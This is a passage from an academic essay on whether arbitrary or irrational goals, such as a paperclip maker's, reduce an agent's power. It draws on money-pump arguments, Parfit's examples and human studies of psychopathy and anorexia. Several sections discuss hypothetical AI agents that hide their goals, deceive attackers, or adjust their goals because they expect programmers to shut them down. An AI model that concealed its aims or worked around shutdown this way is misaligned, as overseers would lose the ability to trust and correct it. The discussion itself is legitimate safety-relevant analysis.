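| Changes at midnight, no foresight | Pays £1 to swap | Pays £50 to swap back | Mild pain on Wednesday, £51 poorer |
| Changes at midnight, with foresight | Refuses | No trade | Mild pain on Wednesday, no money lost |
| Indifferent to Tuesdays at all times | Pays £1 to swap | Refuses to swap back | Agony on Tuesday, £1 poorer |

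Indy and Chappell's man both belong in the bottom row. Each spends £1 and gets what he wanted, and on Tuesday neither sees any reason to pay £50. So the trick that costs the midnight man £51 doesn't work on Chappell's man, even though Chappell considers him the clearest case of irrationality. A swindler could still cheat him by persuading him on a Tuesday that it was Wednesday, but this would exploit a false belief about the date, and false beliefs make anyone easy to cheat. A day of agony might also stop him from working or thinking clearly, but he can take that into account, as he would with a day under anaesthetic.

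The midnight man loses his money because of a preference reversal, which happens when an agent changes how it ranks the same options over time without getting any new information. An agent that always wants as many paperclips as possible has no such reversal, however pointless its goal is.

### Reversals that most people find reasonable

Preference reversals also occur in people whose goals seem sensible. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which you wake up in hospital and can't remember yesterday. A nurse tells you that you either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the longer one. Yet if both operations were still in the future, they would prefer the shorter one. Philosophers call this attitude future-bias, and some think there would be something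 wrong with a person who lacked it.

Dougherty imagines a woman called Victoria who cares as much about one hour of future pain as about five hours of past pain. On Saturday she decides to spend five unpleasant hours on Sunday clearing rubbish from a riverbank, because that much unpleasantness would count as doing her share. Once she has finished, those five hours count only as much as one future hour, so by Saturday's standard she still owes four. If she kept recalculating, she wouldn't be satisfied until she had worked for 25 hours.

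Dougherty has also argued that a future-biased person who dislikes risk will accept a series of insurance deals that leave her with less money and no compensating benefit. He takes such results as evidence that future-bias is irrational. If he is right, almost everyone has this irrational attitude, including the most successful people alive, so it can't do much damage to their power. Otherwise, a rational attitude can still cost people money.

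It is also easier to show that some attitudes weaken a person than that they are irrational. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock on the edge of a cliff without a rope. He doesn't care at all about what a fall would do to him later. Parfit and David Sobel think future agony always gives a person a reason to avoid it now. Street and others think a person's reasons depend on his present desires, so the hiker may have no such reason. Shemmer thinks future pain sometimes gives us reasons now, but not always. Whoever is right, the hiker will find it harder to do almost anything he wants if he breaks his neck.

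### Preferences that go round in a circle

An agent can also lose money without changing its mind. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay £1 to have A instead of B. She starts with A. Someone offers to trade her C for A, then B for C, and she accepts both times. He then offers her A if she gives him B and £1, and she accepts again. She now has A again but £1 less, and he can repeat the trades, which is why philosophers call her a money pump.

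The obvious reply is that she should have looked ahead. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who saw "which way the wind is blowing" would refuse to go on. She could use backward induction, working out her last choice first. She knows that if she holds B, she will pay £1 for A. So when she holds C, she can either keep it or end up with A minus £1, and she prefers C. She therefore makes the first trade, stops there and pays nothing.

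Rabinowicz writes in *Money Pump with Foresight* that he used to accept this reply but found a way around it in 1997. In his version, the exploiter makes offers in three rounds and repeats any offer the agent refuses. In the final round she will always accept, because every offer gives her something she prefers to what she has. Working backwards from there, she sees that refusing the first offer would leave her with B in the end, while accepting it would leave her with A minus £1. She prefers A minus £1, so she accepts all three offers, even though she foresees that she will lose money.

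One weakness of this argument is that it relies on what she would do after making a mistake. If she had irrationally refused the first offer, she might reasonably stop trusting herself to choose well later, and her calculation would collapse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by having the exploiter ask for the money at the start:

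1. She can pay £1 to keep A, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

She would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. So at step 2 she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At step 1, then, she is choosing between A minus £1 and B, and she pays the £1. Here every sensible choice ends the game, so she never has to predict what she would do after a foolish one.

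Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a longer version could take a million dollars from her. It works only if she will always pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much she is already paying. The exploiter needs about 100 million offers in reserve, but he makes only the first, because she accepts it and pays slightly more than a million dollars.

Foresight is therefore not a complete defence, but choosing a plan and sticking to it may be. The philosopher Ned McClennen recommended this and called it being resolute. The woman could decide to keep A and turn down every offer, although she would sometimes have to refuse something she preferred at that moment. Rabinowicz thinks rationality does not require this of her, and he doubts that her exposure to the pump proves her preferences irrational. Either way, her power depends on whether she can hold firm and whether she meets someone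 who knows her preferences well enough to exploit them.

Circular preferences can arise from an ordinary goal. Rabinowicz retells an example of a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas tree balls, each with one red, one blue and one green ball. She can tell two shades of a colour apart only if they are different enough. The only difference she can see between the first and second boxes is that the second has a nicer blue. Between the second and third, she sees only that the third has a nicer green, and between the third and first, only that the first has a nicer red. So she prefers the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, although all she wants is a pretty tree. An agent that ranks plans only by how many paperclips they yield can't have circular preferences, because if one plan yields more than a second, and the second yields more than a third,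 the first also yields more than the third.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses pumps of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the theory behind the planner's rule. If these arguments work, the way for an agent to be safe from money pumps is to follow that rule, which it can do whether it wants paperclips or hospital beds.

### Goals that limit their holder by what they ask for

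A perfectly consistent goal may still lead its holder to weaken itself. The mind in Bostrom's example, which urgently wants to be stupid, will soon be weak. But a mind that wants to spend as many years as possible being stupid has a reason to get rich first and hire guards, so that nobody can cure it.

Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be irrational to want to stay down a cave longer than anyone else, or to want to become notorious by assassinating someone. The caver's goal keeps him underground, where he can't do much. The assassin's goal may be irrational too, but it doesn't confine him, and it gives him reasons to learn to shoot, forge documents and win people's trust.

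A goal can also make its holder miserable without making her weak. Parfit's example is Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, even though she believes it is irrational to do what is worse for her. But this desire also makes her books better. Parfit adds that she would be worse off without it, because her work would bore her.

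Wanting very little can make an agent weaker, although few people would call such a goal irrational. An agent that wants only five paperclips may turn down a gamble that would probably make it rich. It can still get its five paperclips, so in one sense it has all the power it needs. But it is vulnerable when someone else wants what it has. A hermit who wants only a cabin by a lake may have no money for lawyers if a mining company wants the land.

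Honesty is another admirable aim that can harm its holder. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong, it will raid the surrounding fields instead, which does less damage. Suppose the defender loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed.

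If the attacker knows that the defender is willing to lie, it ignores whatever the defender says and raids the fields, so the defender always loses 10. A defender known to be unable to lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. This defender loses nothing when the castle is strong and 100 when it is weak. Each happens half the time, so the average loss is 50. Honesty would be the better policy only if the defender lost more than 50 in a raid.

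Honesty helps when the agent needs someone to believe a promise. In another of their examples, a machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice knows that once she has done so, the machine will have nothing to gain by rewarding her, so she doesn't treat it well. If the machine visibly hated breaking its word, she would believe it, and both would gain. Whether an honest agent is stronger or weaker than a liar therefore depends on whether it mostly faces attackers or possible partners.

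### Goals that other people can see

A goal's effect on its holder's power also depends on how others react to the goal. Parfit considered a person who never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. If others know this, they will exclude him from agreements that require people to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. He could solve this by becoming trustworthy, or by seeming trustworthy and breaking promises in secret, which may be even better for him. If cheap and accurate lie detectors made everyone's motives obvious, only becoming trustworthy would work.

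A paperclip maker would have a similar problem. Few suppliers would deal with it if they knew it would melt down their lorries as soon as it could. They would avoid it because it is dangerous, not because its goal is odd. Someone who collects airline sick bags can easily get a mortgage, while a company with an ordinary desire for profit may find no partners if it has cheated all its previous ones.

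The paperclip maker could hide its goal, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström point out that agents tend to reveal what they want through what they do, and that an agent acting against its goals to mislead others gives up some of what it wants. They also imagine a machine that actually changes its goals. It expects its programmers to switch it off, so it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, calculating that it will make more paperclips this way than it would have otherwise.

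They expect the pressure to depend on the competition. A machine much stronger than everyone else can ignore what others think of its goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably compromise. If many equal competitors can't agree on limits and a slight disadvantage is fatal, the survivors will care about almost nothing except influencing one another. This pressure would wear away a goal of providing hospital beds just as it would a goal of making paperclips.

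### What people assume about clever machines

People often have to decide whether to trust an agent before they know what it wants. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett tested whether people infer good morals from intelligence, using nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In the main studies, British participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Those told the agent was highly intelligent rated it as more moral than those told its intelligence was low. In another study, a fictional scientific breakthrough raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants then rated it as more moral than before, and the effect was larger for the AI than for Tom.

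Participants might have meant only that a clever agent understands moral rules better. So Myers and Everett next defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to instrumental competence. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. Greater intelligence raised both ratings, though it raised moral competence more. In the study that used a breakthrough, the effect on perceived motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom (standardised effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.56). People also trusted the AI much more after the breakthrough, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

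The results about danger were less consistent. In one study, more intelligence made the AI seem very slightly less dangerous. In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These findings suggest that people would give a capable machine with a hidden paperclip goal some credit for good motives it didn't have. But the participants rated imaginary agents from short descriptions that didn't mention a strange goal, and they weren't risking their own money. These studies therefore can't tell us how quickly people would stop trusting the machine once they learned of its goal.

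Participants also made the opposite inference, rating agents with poor morals as less intelligent, and they rated the immoral man especially low. Myers and Everett cite earlier work by Stellar and Willer, who found that people judged those who behaved immorally to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. This is close to the inference about agent A. If people judge a real opponent to be less competent because its aims are plainly bad, they may take too few precautions, which would give the opponent an advantage.

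### When it pays to look mad

Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" isn't always an advantage in a conflict. A person facing extortion might do well to drug himself, or to break the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a careless attitude to their own injuries, which makes them harder to threaten and better at making threats. He also mentioned that English law once severely punished people who paid off pirates raiding the coast. Pirates have less to gain from threatening people who can't easily give in, though the law may seem cruel to the victims.

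Schelling stressed that people can be irrational in many ways. They may have inconsistent values, calculate badly or fail to receive messages. Being unable to hear threats can help someone in a negotiation, but it is hard to see how calculating badly would help anyone plan a bank robbery.

Parfit developed Schelling's point with a story in which an armed robber breaks into his house, orders him to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away. If Parfit opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. So Parfit drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and begs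 him to go on. The robber can do nothing except leave.

It was rational for Parfit to take the drug, but what he did under its influence was still irrational. Parfit later defended the same distinction in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), against the view that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition it was best to acquire.

The drug also took away most of Parfit's ability to plan. A strange final goal can protect its holder from threats without this disadvantage. If a kidnapper threatened on Monday to torture the Tuesday man the next day, the man would not care, but a threat to torture him on Wednesday would work as usual. Similarly, a paperclip maker wouldn't open a safe to save hostages, but it might open one to save a warehouse full of paperclips.

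An agent that wants as much as possible of something may be unusually easy to threaten. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström discuss a stranger who claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy a vast number of paperclips unless a paperclip-making machine does what the stranger asks. Suppose the threat covers 10^20 paperclips and the machine thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that it is real. Giving in would save an expected 100 million paperclips, so the machine would give up anything it valued less than that. An agent that wanted to save as many lives as possible would be vulnerable to the same kind of threat.

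An arbitrary demand can also improve an agent's bargaining position. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get that much, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. But if both have this attitude, neither gets anything. If agents without the attitude split the money equally with each other, a demanding agent does better on average than they do, as long as fewer than 60 per cent of the agents it meets are equally demanding.

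They also imagine a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies. It openly changes its goal to hating green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the universe ends up with more paperclips, as it originally wanted. The new goal is even more absurd than the old one, and it works only because other agents can see it.

The table compares these features of goals. The middle column gives the verdicts of philosophers who think that reason can condemn goals at all.

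| Feature of the goal | Does reason condemn it? | Does it cost power? |
|---|---|---|
| A pointless but stable aim, such as making paperclips | Yes | Not by itself |
| Indifference to future Tuesdays that reverses at midnight | Yes | Yes, through bad trades or the effort of preventing them |
| Indifference to Tuesdays at all times | Yes in Chappell's version; disputed in Indy's | Not through these trades |
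| Caring less about past pain than future pain | Disputed; most people think not | Sometimes, but probably little |
| Preferences that go round in a circle | Usually yes | Yes, if someone can exploit them |
| Wanting to be stupid | Probably | Yes, once the agent succeeds |
| Wanting very little | No | Often, in a contest with others |
| Refusing to deceive | No | Yes against some attackers; it can help with partners |
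| An aim that visibly threatens others | Often | Yes, unless the agent hides it or is too strong to need others |
| Not caring about what others threaten | Often | No; it can add power |

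## Evidence from people: do bad ends go with poor practical reasoning?

Even when a strange goal does not itself harm its holder, whatever produced the goal might have harmed the holder in other ways. If the causes of bad ends usually harm practical reasoning too, then agent A's irrational goal G is evidence that A plans badly. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studying people.

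No group of people closely resembles a paperclip maker. People with strong psychopathic traits mostly want ordinary things, such as money and excitement, but care very little about anyone they hurt in getting them. Some people with anorexia nervosa want to be thin more than they want to stay alive, which is closer to having an arbitrary goal. The leaders of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo pursued an aim that almost everyone outside the sect thought mad.

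### Learning what is true and learning what is right

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to things that matter ethically, such as harm and unfairness. If so, engineers could not leave ethics out of a highly intelligent machine without also leaving out part of how it solves problems.

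Railton's argument starts with infants, who need to predict the people who feed and protect them. To do this well, an infant has to work out what those people want and believe, and notice that it differs from what she wants and believes. Foraging animals build mental maps that are not centred on themselves, and Railton thinks children build similar maps of their social world, which show who helps, who harms and who is reliable. A child with such a map already has much of what she needs for ethical judgement. Three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule that they think is harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

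Learning also requires trust. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked would never get that proof, and one who refused to rely on other people would never learn whom to trust. Railton thinks children therefore begin by trusting and cooperating, and become more selective with experience. He attributes language, culture and much of what we call human intelligence to this habit.

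Railton cites research on psychopathy as "suggestive evidence". It indicates that psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. This would help explain why they struggle to keep to long-term plans.

Railton admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But he argues that exploiting a community that gathers knowledge is different from building one. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for their own advantage.

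This reply does little to show that agent A would be weak. A world populated only by paperclip makers and staple makers might never develop much science, but a single paperclip maker in our world could read our textbooks. In his account of social learning, Railton says an artificial system could have a kind of empathy if it modelled other people's inner states and gave their goals independent weight. Yudkowsky's planner would need only the modelling. Dung similarly replies to Railton that moral understanding need not bring moral motivation. But the two might develop together in practice.

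### Injuries that damage both

Brain injuries provide some of the best evidence for Railton's view. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. He still scored very well on intelligence tests and could talk sensibly about moral problems. But he lost his job, went bankrupt in a business with a disreputable partner, and could spend hours deciding where to eat dinner.

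In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse, and both planned badly for the future. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Railton would predict this if the early damage had stopped them from learning about both consequences and morality.

Two patients are too few to show how often this happens. EVR's case also counts against a simple link between bad ends and poor practical reasoning. After his operation, he still wanted a job and a family, but he had become terrible at keeping them. So an injury can ruin someone's practical reasoning without giving him bad ends. The question is how often people have bad ends without poor practical reasoning.

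### Psychopathy and intelligence

Researchers usually measure psychopathy in prisoners with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. An interviewer scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2, based on the interview and official records, and many studies count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. The items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers charm, lying, manipulation, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers an impulsive way of life and a history of antisocial behaviour.

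Factor 1 is closer to a measure of bad ends. Factor 2 includes a lack of long-term plans, so if a study finds that people with high total scores plan poorly, that is partly because poor planning raises the score.

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed good intelligence among the psychopath's features in 1941, and films have since made the evil genius a familiar character. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, tested the link between intelligence and these traits by combining 94 studies, which had 46,784 participants in total. They measured each link with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two traits are unrelated.

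| Psychopathic trait | Correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | −.07 |
| Factor 1 as a whole | .01 (not significant) |
| Charm, lying and manipulation | .14 |
| Callousness and lack of remorse | −.16 |
| Factor 2 as a whole | −.09 |

A correlation of −.07 means that differences in psychopathy account for about half of one per cent of the differences in intelligence. Callousness fits Railton's hypothesis best, because callous people scored lower, but the effect is small. A correlation of −.16 predicts that someone two standard deviations more callous than average will score about five points below average on a standard IQ scale. Contrary to the hypothesis, manipulative people scored slightly higher than others.

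Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found almost the same overall correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, −.075, using data from 34,253 people. The other two "dark" traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, calculating readiness to use people), had no significant relationship with intelligence. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, found no consistent relationship between the dark traits and intelligence in 48 samples, though they left out prisoners and psychiatric patients.

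Michels found a stronger correlation, −.32, when he pooled the original data from seven studies covering 966 people. Most of those studies had separately found about −.1. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation. If one study recruited violent young offenders with little schooling and another recruited calmer, better educated adults, the difference between the groups would appear as a link between psychopathy and low intelligence. Michels trusted the result from the larger set of studies more.

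### Planning and self-control

Intelligence tests are a poor guide to whether someone can resist an impulse or work out a sequence of steps. Psychologists call such abilities executive functions. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart et al., 2024) combined 50 studies of these abilities, with a total of 5,694 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse overall, by 0.23 of a standard deviation, so a typical person in that group would still do better than about 41 per cent of the comparison group.

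The gap was larger for planning, at half a standard deviation, but Burghart et al. thought the true figure was probably smaller because journals seem to have published too few studies that found no effect. The deficits were linked mainly to an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle. Interpersonal and affective traits, such as callousness, were almost unrelated to overall performance. Boldness, meaning a lack of fear under stress, was linked to better working memory.

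Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, found a similar split among 811 prisoners in the United States. The more charming and manipulative men were better at producing words that start with a given letter. Men with the highest possible score for manipulation were predicted to do more than one standard deviation better than men with the lowest. Men with a longer history of antisocial behaviour were worse at holding back an automatic response. No single psychopathic trait significantly predicted performance on a planning test that involves moving pieces between pegs in as few moves as possible.

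Delfin, Andiné and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, suggest how impulsiveness might lead to bad planning. Among 214 men, those with a more impulsive and irresponsible way of life spent less time thinking before they started a planning task. More callous men also used a less efficient strategy in a memory task.

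### Learning from punishment

Laboratory studies have also found that psychopaths learn poorly from some punishments. In 1957, David Lykken asked people to find their way through a maze by pressing levers, some of which gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the route as well as the others did but were worse at avoiding the shocks. In 1970, Frank Schmauk tried different punishments and found that psychopathic participants learned to avoid losing money about as well as anyone else. So some of what looks like poor learning may be indifference to the punishment, and the same could be true of an AI that cares only about making paperclips.

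But psychopathic people do sometimes lose money that they presumably want. Joseph Newman and colleagues showed this in 1987 with a 100-card game that players could stop at any time. The chance of losing was 10 per cent for each of the first ten cards and rose by 10 percentage points with every further ten. If each card wins or loses one token, a player who stops after 50 cards will be 20 tokens ahead on average, while one who plays to the end will be 10 tokens down. The psychopathic prisoners played for longer and lost more than other prisoners. When the researchers made everyone wait five seconds after each card and showed them their results, the difference disappeared. This looks like a failure to pause and notice what has changed, which would be a handicap in pursuing any goal.

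Callousness may not cause such failures. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, compared 17 violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 28 who had only the personality disorder, and 21 people who had not offended. The two groups of offenders did not differ from each other, but both learned poorly from punishment and made worse decisions than the non-offenders. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, a study of 60 offenders playing a dice game, likewise found that antisocial traits went with riskier choices, and that those traits correlated with good play at −.35. Neither callousness nor intelligence was significantly related to how well the men played.

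### Whether psychopaths know what is wrong

If psychopaths could not tell right from wrong, their lack of concern for others might come from a failure to learn. James Blair's 1995 study, which *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* calls influential, seemed to show such a failure. Blair asked ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals and ten other patients about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think a teacher's permission would make talking acceptable, but not hitting. The psychopathic patients tended to treat both as wrong even if the teacher allowed them.

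The psychopaths in Blair's study failed the test by being too strict, and Blair suggested that they might have wanted to look reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent this in a study of 109 prisoners by telling them how many of the acts were moral offences, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told moral offences from the other acts, although IQ and some separate psychopathic traits did.

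In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people about moral dilemmas. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone by direct physical contact than from a distance, even when either act would save more lives. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Their results are better evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care, because the dilemmas tested people's judgements and not their concern for others.

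Later work mostly supports this. According to the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, psychopathic people very often classify acts such as theft and charity as others do, though the evidence is mixed. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked American online workers either what they found acceptable or what society would. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ somewhat from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's. The amoralist, who understands morality but doesn't care about it, may therefore be a fair but imperfect description of many psychopaths.

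### People who were never caught

Many of these studies recruited prisoners, and the police are less likely to catch people who plan well. This can distort the results in either direction. Suppose that callousness and planning are completely unrelated, so that half of all callous people plan well and so do half of everyone else. Suppose also that callous people and bad planners are both more likely to end up in prison:

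| Group | Good planners in prison | Bad planners in prison | Good planners as a share of prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 callous people | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 33 per cent |
| 1,000 other people | 5 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 11 per cent |

A researcher who compared callous prisoners with the public would wrongly conclude that callous people plan badly, because only 33 per cent of those prisoners plan well, compared with 50 per cent of the public. Comparing them with other prisoners would lead to the opposite error, that callous people plan unusually well.

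Studies outside prison help a little. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the overall link between psychopathy and intelligence did not differ significantly between prison, clinical and community samples. But impulsive and antisocial traits were linked to lower non-verbal intelligence only among patients and prisoners. Few people in community samples have very high psychopathy scores, so these samples provide little evidence about the most extreme cases.

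In 2001, Sharon Ishikawa and colleagues looked for psychopathic people at temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles. Some had convictions, while 13 had committed crimes but never been convicted. The unconvicted men did better than the convicted ones on a card-sorting task in which players have to notice that the rule has changed. Thirteen men are too few for a firm conclusion, but a study of prisoners would miss people like them.

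Job performance is another possible test, though it measures how well people serve their employer's goals rather than their own. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis of 166 samples that linked psychopathic traits to worse performance. But an employee who performs badly because he takes long breaks and steals from the stockroom may be getting exactly what he wants.

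### Anorexia and the ability to decide

People with anorexia nervosa often pursue weight loss with great discipline, following demanding rules for years and hiding it from their families. In a study published in 2006, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard test of the ability to make treatment decisions, which covers whether patients understand their illness, see that the facts apply to them, and can compare the options. But in longer interviews, some said being thin mattered more to them than their health or even their life.

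Tan and colleagues thought the usual tests of competence missed something important, because a patient could reason well from values that her illness had given her. They called these "pathological values" and suggested that having them might make a patient less competent to refuse treatment. Critics worry that doctors could use this idea to overrule anyone whose values they dislike. But both sides can accept that a patient may reason well about treatment while having values that are terrible for her.

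Anorexia sometimes impairs reasoning. Some of Tan's patients knew that anorexia can kill but found it hard to believe that it might kill them. In a 2016 Dutch study of 70 women with severe anorexia, Isis Elzakkers and colleagues reported that psychiatrists judged about a third to have a reduced ability to decide about treatment. These women tended to weigh less than the others and to find it harder to switch between mental tasks.

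Starvation may explain part of this. In an experiment in Minnesota during the Second World War, 36 healthy men lived on about half their usual food for six months. They became obsessed with food and complained that they couldn't concentrate, although their scores on intellectual tests hardly changed. If hunger makes a patient's reasoning worse, her goal weakens her because pursuing it requires her to starve. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would have no reason to deprive itself of the energy it needs to run.

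Many patients also have mixed feelings about being thin, so they are not single-minded in the way that philosophers imagine a paperclip maker to be. The 29 young women whom Tan and colleagues interviewed for a later study generally thought that doctors should be able to treat someone against her will to save her life.

### Unwise decisions in English law

Courts in England and Wales have to separate bad choices from an inability to choose. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". A person lacks capacity only if a disturbance of the mind or brain makes him unable to do at least one of these things:

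- understand the relevant information
- remember it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision
- communicate the decision

A 1994 case, from before the Act, shows how narrow this kind of question is. C was a 68-year-old man with schizophrenia who falsely believed he had had a great career in medicine. He had gangrene in his foot and refused an amputation, though a surgeon thought he had only a 15 per cent chance of surviving without one. The judge decided that, despite his delusions, C understood the surgeon's advice, believed it and could weigh it, so the hospital could not amputate without his consent. C recovered after less drastic treatment.

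The rule is harder to apply when a person's values are part of an illness. In 2012, a judge heard the case of E, an intelligent 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia who was refusing food. He ruled that her fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the reasons for eating, and allowed doctors to feed her against her will. A critic could say that E did weigh those reasons but gave them very little importance compared with staying thin.

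We can't tell from a single refusal which description is right, but we could test this by changing the facts. Someone who is weighing her options should become more willing to accept the treatment if it becomes less unpleasant, or if it would let her live for fifty more years instead of one. Someone who refuses whatever the facts are may not be weighing anything, although she might have a value so strong that nothing on offer can outweigh it. The same test would work on a machine. A paperclip maker would be weighing its options very well if it accepted every offer that would bring it more paperclips and refused all the others.

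The law separates the quality of a decision from the ability to make one, and the argument about agent A should do the same. But legal capacity is a low standard. Many people who can legally decide for themselves couldn't organise a simple event, so passing the legal test doesn't show that someone is good at planning.

### Money and failure in Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a small yoga school in Tokyo in the 1980s. He taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it and build a spiritual kingdom. Eventually he also taught that killing people could benefit their souls. By 1995, the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. In March that year, members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

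The aim helped the sect gather resources. More than a thousand members renounced ordinary life, handed over their savings and worked for almost nothing. The sect also sold courses and ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops, and some estimates put its wealth at about a billion dollars. It recruited young scientists, engineers and doctors from good universities. They didn't have to be stupid to join, and some seem to have joined because ordinary careers looked pointless to them.

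But the sect also failed repeatedly. In 1990, all 25 of its candidates for parliament lost. It spent years trying to make biological weapons but harmed no one with them. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They concluded that the sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and pay for projects but also distorted them, partly because it was hard to tell the leader that something wasn't working. Within months of the attack in Tokyo, the police had arrested Asahara and most of his senior followers.

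Some of these failures came from false beliefs, such as Asahara's confidence in his own prophecies. Others came from having a leader whom nobody could contradict, which has also ruined companies with ordinary commercial aims. The unquestioning devotion that brought in money and free labour probably made members less willing to report mistakes. If so, the aim both helped and hurt the sect, though a machine pursuing the same aim wouldn't need devotion to get resources.

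Aum Shinrikyo shows that people can pursue a mad aim badly and still kill. It can't show how often mad aims and competence go together, because it is famous for getting further than almost any other doomsday sect. Most such sects never harm outsiders.

### Minds that learn differently

Human traits often go together because they share causes. Poverty, neglect, brain injuries and genes can each affect both how someone treats others and how well they plan. These causes don't apply to machines. A fault in a machine's training might damage both its goals and its skills, but we can't learn how likely this is from studies of prisoners.

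Correlations between human abilities have already proved a poor guide to machines. People who play chess at the highest level can also hold a conversation and recognise a cat, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Concern for others might similarly accompany practical skill in people without being necessary for it. Dung allows for this possibility when he suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans.

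Railton's hypothesis would matter more for a machine that learned as children do, by depending on other people and working with them. Developers now train many AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of praise, blame and explanations of why people act as they do. A system that learned its skills from this writing might also pick up some human values, although the writing also includes a great deal about fraud.

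Even if the human figures applied to machines, they would offer little protection. With a correlation of −.16 between callousness and intelligence, a very large number of callous people are still clever. If developers kept only the systems that performed best, they would discard the poor planners, and the remaining systems with bad goals would be competent.

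## Evidence from AI systems with arbitrary or unwanted goals

Researchers can try to give an AI system a pointless or otherwise bad goal and see how its abilities change, which they can't do with a person. They can train two copies of the same system differently and compare what each can do. If bad goals ruined practical skill in machines, the copy with the bad goal should do worse.

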